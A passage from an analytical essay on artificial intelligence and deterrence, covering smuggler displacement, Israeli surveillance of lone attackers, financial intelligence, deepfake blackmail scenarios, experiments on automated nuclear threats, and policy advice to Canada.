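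Lindelauf's game assumes that the smugglers will land drugs somewhere, so it shows how to limit evasion but not whether anyone would give up smuggling. It also suits patrols better than software, because a blind spot in software stays in the same place until someone fixes it.

### Displacement and adaptation

Criminologists call it displacement when crime moves elsewhere after the authorities protect one place. Suppose the smuggler in the example has a second route, longer and less profitable, worth +1. The smuggler ignores it as long as the first route is worth +4, but switches to it when the first falls to −5. An agency that watches only the first route sees traffic there stop and may report a success, although the smuggling continues.

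It would be partly right, because the smuggler now earns 1 instead of 4, and others with slightly higher costs may find neither route profitable. Wilner and colleagues accept both readings. Having to adapt burdens the adversary, which strengthens denial, but it can also produce more sophisticated adversaries and new kinds of crime. In the example, the agency would have to push the profit from both routes below zero to deter this smuggler.

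Smugglers can also keep the same route and feed the authorities false data. Wilner and colleagues report that when the EU used AI to intercept more of the boats carrying migrants to Italy and Spain, smugglers sent out misleading mobile phone data to confuse the tracking. Wilner and colleagues don't say how often this happened or how many boats got through because of it, but the smugglers had apparently worked out roughly how the authorities were finding them. Deterrence requires adversaries to know what the authorities can do, but these smugglers used that knowledge to improve their methods.

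### Lone attackers and the Shin Bet

Wilner and Babb cite Ganor's view that AI makes counterterrorism intelligence officers more efficient without making them redundant. Officers used to begin with a suspicion and look for evidence of it. Software can instead map contacts between people across millions of records and flag people the officers had never heard of.

According to Ganor, Israeli agencies developed these methods mainly to find lone attackers. They have no accomplices and may need only a kitchen knife or the family car, so informers and phone taps reveal little. Their social media posts are often the best evidence. An attacker who stops posting to avoid arrest gives up some of the publicity that made the attack attractive. This gives the authorities an advantage they lack against smugglers, who lose nothing by leaving a phone behind.

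The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, counted 163 attacks by individuals and independent networks in 2015, 108 in 2016 and 54 in 2017. Its director, Nadav Argaman, credited changes in technology, intelligence and operations, and said that the service had located about 2,200 potential lone attackers in 2016 and more than 1,100 in 2017. It is unclear from these figures how much of the decline was due to deterrence. Preventing attacks by imprisoning attackers counts as defeat, not deterrence, and some decline was likely anyway because the count starts during a wave of violence.

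The Israeli authorities also warned some of the people they had identified, and sometimes their parents. These warnings are the clearest use of deterrence in Ganor's account. The authorities let potential attackers know that they are being watched and imply that they can stay free if they do nothing, without having to reveal which post attracted attention. But many of the people warned might never have attacked anyone. Ganor cites an estimate by Timme Bisgaard Munk that an algorithm could wrongly flag 100,000 innocent people for every real terrorist.

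For this reason, Ganor advises governments not to judge AI by how many attacks they say they have foiled. If that number is far higher than the number of actual attacks, security forces may be arresting harmless people. Ganor also reports that Israel held some suspects without trial, in administrative detention, and did not explain what it suspected them of. This weakens the reassurance on which deterrence depends.

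### Following the money

Threats are more likely to deter people who finance terrorism or launder criminal profits, because they have money and careers to lose. Corinne Ibalanky and Wilner wrote about this area in *Applying AI to Canada's Financial Intelligence System* (2025). Ibalanky's Open Canada article, *The Garbage-In, Garbage-Out Problem in Fighting Dirty Money*, argues that such AI works only as well as its data, oversight and governance allow.

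Data matters for deterrence because software cannot analyse a payment that nobody has recorded. If banks miss a launderer's transactions or describe them badly, better software will hardly change the launderer's chance of getting caught. Canada's financial intelligence agency, FINTRAC (2024), has made AI a central part of its modernisation, but it relies on other organisations for much of its information. The Global Risk Institute's *FIFAI II* records that FINTRAC co-hosted a workshop on AI and financial crime in October 2025 for more than 60 people from banks, insurers, credit unions, regulators and technology companies.

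A version of the signalling dilemma also arises in financial intelligence. FINTRAC's *2024–25 Annual Report* lists deterrence among the aims of more than two dozen assessments of money laundering, terrorist financing and related crimes. The agency uses them to tell businesses and the public about methods that criminals have begun to use. Bank staff need these descriptions to recognise suspicious payments, but launderers can use them to see which methods to abandon. Publication may still be worthwhile if it makes the cheapest methods unsafe and leaves launderers with slower or more expensive ones.

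### How to tell deterrence from displacement

Wilner and Babb acknowledge that measuring success is difficult, because researchers would have to show that AI caused something not to happen. They call for case studies and, where possible, statistical tests. Police in Jinan could have run such a test. They planned to put cameras at 50 junctions and could have drawn lots to choose the first 25. Observers would then have counted jaywalkers at all 50 junctions and on nearby streets. A fall at the junctions with cameras and a matching rise on nearby streets would have meant that pedestrians were jaywalking elsewhere instead.

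A border study could work in a similar way, but it would need a measure of smuggling that doesn't depend on the AI, because better software finds more smugglers even when fewer people try. Guards could search a small random sample of vehicles at every crossing, before and after the change. Researchers could also vary the announcement separately from the technology, by drawing lots to place each crossing in one of four groups:

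| | No announcement | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing methods** | Baseline for comparison | Effect of belief alone |
| **New AI** | Effect of detection alone | Effect of both together |

If the secret AI led to more arrests but the random searches found as much smuggling as before, the AI would have defeated smugglers without deterring them. If smuggling fell wherever there was an announcement, even without new AI, then smugglers' belief in the AI would explain most of the deterrence. A government might refuse to announce technology it did not have, but researchers could still compare the other three groups.

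To measure displacement, the researchers would also track the nearest crossings and some too distant for smugglers to use instead. Suppose that monthly attempts fall from 100 to 40 at a protected crossing, rise from 100 to 145 across its neighbours, and stay at 100 at the distant ones. Of the 60 attempts that disappeared, 45 would have moved to the neighbouring crossings, leaving at most 15 that the AI had deterred. Some of those 15 might also have shifted to forged papers or a sea route. Smugglers' fees would offer a further check. If demand has not changed, a rise in fees along the whole border probably means that smuggling has become harder everywhere, whereas steady fees suggest that the new routes are nearly as good as the old ones.

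This design would not suit terrorism because attacks are too rare to compare across sites. Researchers would learn more from abandoned plots. Court records and interviews with former members of terrorist groups could show what the plotters knew about the surveillance, when they learned it, and whether they gave up violence or only changed their plan.

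## Weaker states, deepfakes and unequal ethical limits

Governments used AI at Europe's borders, and smugglers had to work around it. Wilner and Babb also consider how a small state or an armed group could use AI to coerce a much stronger opponent. They think commercial AI makes this easier, and that a government willing to ignore ethical limits may gain a further advantage.

### Buying what others invent

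Nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles came out of state programmes, and other countries found them slow and expensive to copy. Most AI comes from companies that develop it to sell. Wilner and Babb, following Horowitz, argue that if companies stay ahead, armed forces around the world can buy new AI soon after it appears, and the country that invented it loses its head start. If government laboratories pull ahead, they argue, restrictions on sales slow the spread, and the inventor can use its advantage to coerce others for longer.

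In 2019, companies seemed to be ahead of armed forces in AI. Wilner and Babb knew of no public evidence that any armed force had better AI than firms such as Google or the Chinese company SenseTime, although a secret programme would leave no such evidence. They also cite M. L. Cummings, who thought the defence industry was falling behind because the best engineers could find better-paid work elsewhere.

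A weak state that buys the same software as a strong one still has fewer soldiers and ships. Wilner and Babb expect weak states to make up part of the difference with imagination. They cite Alina Polyakova, who expects Russia to use commercially available AI for cyberattacks and disinformation against stronger states. They also suggest, while admitting it may be fanciful, a "doomsday" drone that would carry a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon and could retaliate even after a stronger enemy had struck first. The drone would deter by punishment, but the cyberattacks would only do damage unless Russia attached a demand to them.

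Wilner and Babb add that weak actors may struggle to get suitable training data. A navy can buy image-recognition software, but it still needs thousands of labelled pictures of its rival's ships, taken in bad weather and from awkward angles. Even rich states find this hard. Salt (2025), in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence*, argues that data quality must be central to Canada's plans, because new destroyers and F-35 aircraft will produce far more data than its forces handle now. A lack of data matters less for propaganda or computer code, since a general-purpose model can produce both without any data from the buyer.

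The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence that cheap technology can help the weaker side. Jonathan Berkshire Miller writes that Ukraine built large numbers of low-cost attack drones, as well as sea drones to use against Russia's Black Sea Fleet. According to *Strengthening Canadas Air Defence* (2026), both sides adapted commercial drones, and drones have caused more than 75 per cent of the war's casualties. But people fly many of these drones by remote control, so the war is better evidence about cheap hardware than about AI. Russia responded with drones of its own, which suggests that the advantage may not last when anyone can buy the technology.

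In *Drone warfare is here. Canada must prepare* (The Hill Times, 2025), Jean-François Bélanger and Wilner write that it is too late to slow the spread of drones and that Canada needs to adapt faster. They are probably right about drones, whose parts come from many suppliers, but the most capable AI comes from a few companies, which can refuse customers by choice or on a government's orders.

### Threatening a candidate with a deepfake

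A deepfake is a synthetic video or recording that shows a real person saying or doing something that never happened. Wilner and Babb imagine Russia secretly threatening a candidate for Congress or the presidency with one. The threat would be compellence if Russia wanted the candidate to drop an existing promise to support sanctions, and deterrence if Russia wanted to prevent such a promise.

Wilner and Babb call this a new form of deterrence by delegitimization, presumably because it attacks a reputation. It looks more like blackmail, which is a kind of punishment. In Wilner's account, delegitimization works on the target's beliefs. A deepfake threatens things the candidate values, an election result and a good name, but it doesn't change the candidate's beliefs, since the candidate knows it is false.

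If it is blackmail, Russia would find it hard to reassure a candidate that giving in will stop the threats. Unlike someone who hands over the only print of a genuine photograph, a blackmailer with deepfake software can make another video the next day. Russia might keep its word for the sake of a useful senator, but the candidate would have to trust it to do so.

A blackmailer can demonstrate the capability more easily than a border agency, which may ruin its software by explaining it. The blackmailer can send the candidate the video, though the candidate may then publicize the threat before the video is released. Wilner (2022) recounts a similar case in a paper for the Canadian Global Affairs Institute. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States announced that Russia was planning to release a fabricated video of an attack as a pretext for war. The warning gave audiences a reason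 to doubt any such video, but Russia invaded anyway.

The threat also depends on voters believing what they see. Suppose a candidate leads by 4 points and the video would cut that lead by 10 points if every voter believed it. If the damage is proportional to the share of voters who believe the video, more than 40 per cent must believe it to change the result. If the lead is only 1 point, just over 10 per cent are enough. General distrust of video would therefore protect a candidate with a safe lead much better than one in a close race. Releasing the video on the eve of the vote would also leave little time for a denial.

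Such distrust lets politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. This would weaken the kind of delegitimization that Wilner recommends to democracies in his chapter of the 2024 volume edited by Ouellet and colleagues. He makes three proposals there for deterring disinformation. States could agree on norms for how governments behave in the information environment, so that violators face condemnation. They could discredit the people responsible for disinformation, for example by publicising an autocrat's hidden wealth. They could also make their own societies harder to fool. Wilner's example of this last idea, taken from van Doorn and Brinkel, is the public trial in the Netherlands over the 2014 downing of Flight MH17, which killed 298 people. Each detail that came out in court made Russia's alternative accounts harder to believe.

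All of this requires audiences to accept true evidence. If they come to doubt every recording, they will dismiss real footage of the autocrat's mansion along with a blackmailer's fake. Democracies may lose more from this than their opponents, because their version of delegitimization depends on proof.

Wilner has continued to work on elections and deepfakes. He and Marshall Palmer published *Deterrence and Foreign Election Intervention* (2024), whose subtitle refers to securing democracy through punishment, denial and delegitimization. His Carleton University profile lists a current project on deepfakes as tools of statecraft, strategic communication and coercion.

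A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that deterring election interference is not feasible. Foreign governments usually interfere in secret, and voters rarely learn of it in time. If the interference works, the winner has no reason to punish the government that helped. The commentary adds that no democracy is known to have deterred such an operation, though successful deterrence would be hard to see. These objections are strong against deterrence by punishment but weaker against deterrence by denial, because a country can protect its voter rolls or warn its public about fakes without identifying the culprit. In the blackmail case, a candidate who gave in would also keep quiet, so successful coercion might be as hard to see as successful deterrence.

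In *Pyrite or Panic*, Gavin Wilde (2025) accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to recognise, but he doubts that technology is the right remedy and recommends better institutional safeguards instead. The discussion in Sherman, Wilde and Patja (2025), *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*, places deepfakes in a history of audiovisual fakery that long predates AI. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* takes a view similar to Wilde's, arguing that a certificate of authenticity is useless if people distrust whoever issued it.

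For the threatened candidate, this means detection software matters less than whether a newspaper, court or election authority can convince voters that the video is false. The blackmailer has little to threaten with if voters trust such bodies, but if they don't, a forged letter might work nearly as well as a deepfake. Wilner and Babb's scenario is therefore still possible on Wilde's view, but it depends more on the state of a country's institutions than on the quality of the fake.

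### Does having fewer scruples help?

Wilner and Babb use the term "moral asymmetry" for differences in the ethical and legal limits that states accept on military AI. They wrote that the United States and several European allies opposed letting AI kill without human intervention, and thought China, Russia and Israel might be more willing to allow it.

They expect these differences to weaken alliances. Partners with different rules may refuse to share training data or to act on machine-produced intelligence, and a force that checks every decision may slow down one that does not. An adversary who notices this will take the alliance's threats less seriously. The danger is real but easy to overstate, since NATO has long included some countries that ban anti-personnel mines and others that do not. AI may be harder to work around than mines, because a general can keep mines out of a joint operation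 but cannot easily remove a machine's contribution from a shared intelligence report.

Wilner and colleagues found in their interviews that such attitudes vary widely. Thorsten Wetzling, of a Berlin think tank, traced European differences to history and strategic culture. Germany's experience of authoritarian rule has made it especially keen on regulation and oversight. An Israeli interviewee reported "little resistance" to new technology in national security. Simona Soare saw the main divide as between democracies and other states. A European interviewee said that several people screen any information from AI before anyone acts on it. At the other extreme, China has used predictive software and facial recognition that identifies ethnicity to control Uighurs and other minorities in Xinjiang.

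Regime type explains only part of this, because Israel is a democracy. China's use of AI against its own population also does not show that it would let a machine start a war, since a government with few scruples about surveillance may still be cautious about weapons that could destroy it. China, the United States, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, while Russia has not.

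Wilner and Babb also argue that the ethics of AI developers limit what democracies can field. One interviewee estimated in 2019 that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide determined the next generation of AI. If many of them refused military work, Western forces could fall behind China, where companies are more willing to help the government or have no choice. This doesn't fit easily with the argument about weak states. If anyone can buy advanced AI, a few thousand engineers cannot keep it from the Pentagon for long. If the engineers can withhold it, they or their employers may also be able to keep it from a small state or an armed group. Both arguments could hold if older AI spreads widely while the newest stays with a few companies, but weak actors would then usually be using older AI.

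Their boldest claim is that a state could gain leverage by advertising its willingness to give machines control over the use of force. They add that other states might respond by hiding their own ethical limits to keep opponents from exploiting them. They call this response a twist on Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state makes war more likely without choosing it.

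### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether a state gains leverage by handing control of nuclear weapons to machines. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A computer does not take retaliation into account unless someone programs it to. A leader who gives the decision to a computer gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

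In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. In both versions, respondents read that British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

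Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on 800 members of the British public in September 2023. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports about 400 people in each group. In February 2024, a second public sample of about 1,060 people read milder wording that no longer stressed that a computer would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 British members of parliament read both versions in random order.

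| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out** | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| **Willingness to defy it** | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| **Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use** | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

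In theory, automation makes the threat more believable, which leads people to back down. Only the 2023 sample showed both effects. In 2024 the public found the automated threat more believable but was not clearly less willing to defy it. The MPs were less willing to defy it even though they found it no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for giving in to a machine. The MP result also needs to be replicated because the sample was small, at 117 MPs.

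When respondents were asked about accidents in 2023, automation raised the perceived risk of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO fought and about 13 points if it held back. If respondents used the same scale for both, automation had not made fighting more dangerous relative to restraint, so it gave a purely calculating government no new reason to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might itself persuade a target to back down. But it should do so only if backing down gets Russia to switch the system off, and the threat did not promise that.

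The experiments partly support Wilner and Babb's claim. They show that automation can make some people more inclined to yield, but they leave out the step Wilner considers hardest, convincing an opponent that a computer program exists and works. In the scenario, intelligence agencies had already done that. Outside an experiment, a leader who claimed to have switched on such a system might be bluffing.

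A more credible threat also does not make the world safer. Suppose that 45 of every 100 governments would defy a leader's nuclear threat and 36 would defy an automated one, the same nine-point gap as among the MPs. Automation would then reduce the number of nuclear attacks only if it raised the chance of an attack after each act of defiance by less than a quarter. Since the system exists to make an attack after defiance nearly certain, it would almost surely raise the chance by much more. This calculation also leaves out false alarms, which an automatic launch system would have no officer to catch. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American strike that was not happening, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it an error and did not pass it on.

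Who makes the threat also matters. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the Soviet Union's semi-automated system, Dead Hand, as defensive. The system was designed to pass launch authority to an official in a bunker if the leadership stopped responding after a nuclear attack. In the Estonian scenario, automation protects an invasion, so the invader gains more as the threat becomes more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz advise states not to build such systems but to prepare for adversaries who might.

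### Advice to Canada

Canada has no nuclear weapons and relies on the American nuclear guarantee. In his 2022 paper, Wilner recommends keeping that guarantee strong by modernising NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. He wants Canada to show adversaries its new radars and sensors through open tests, speeches and joint displays, without revealing sensitive technology. "Ambiguity won't easily serve Canada's deterrent objective," he writes. This answer to the signalling problem suits radar better than software, because an observer can watch a radar find a target but cannot see why an algorithm succeeded.

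He also supports a "connected battlespace", in which satellites, sensors and AI give commanders a shared picture quickly enough to respond before an adversary does. The same paper warns that AI could shift the balance towards pre-emption, so Canada would have to decide in advance how to use the extra speed.

Wilner wants more emphasis on denial in conventional war. His models are Ukraine, which made itself "impossible to swallow", and Taiwan's "porcupine" strategy of convincing China that an invasion would fail. Cheap drones suit this approach, but they also threaten the country that adopts it. *Strengthening Canada's Air Defence* points out that small drones are hard to detect on radar and that shooting them down with expensive missiles favours the attacker.

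Wilner thinks Canada can't rely on its allies to deter cyberattacks too small to provoke a joint response. He argues that it should publish its own red lines and be able to punish violations through prosecution, sanctions and cyber operations. Against disinformation, he recommends international norms and the timely release of intelligence. In space, he prioritizes norms and tougher satellites but would not rule out future weapons against an enemy's satellites.

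He also asks the defence department to fund research on deterrence, provide a place to test new ideas, and link research more closely to procurement. Canada's history with drones supports his point about procurement. According to Unpublished's *How Canada Squandered Its Drone Lead*, Canadian firms were leaders in military drones for 25 years, until Canadair sold its systems to the French and German governments in 1987. Without steady government orders, the lead passed to Israel and then to the United States.

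Wilner returned to the subject with Ryan Atkinson in *Artificial Intelligence and National Defence* (2025), a foresight study for the Centre for International Governance Innovation. Balkan Devlen, in *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, thinks Canada should worry less about adopting AI and more about who controls it. Devlen argues that because Canada will not build artificial general intelligence, it should try to shape the rules while it still can. Wilner's 2022 advice mostly concerns what Canada should buy, build and announce. It would help Canada deter a state that uses AI as a weapon, but offers little protection if foreign companies and governments that Canada does not want to threaten make the important decisions about AI.
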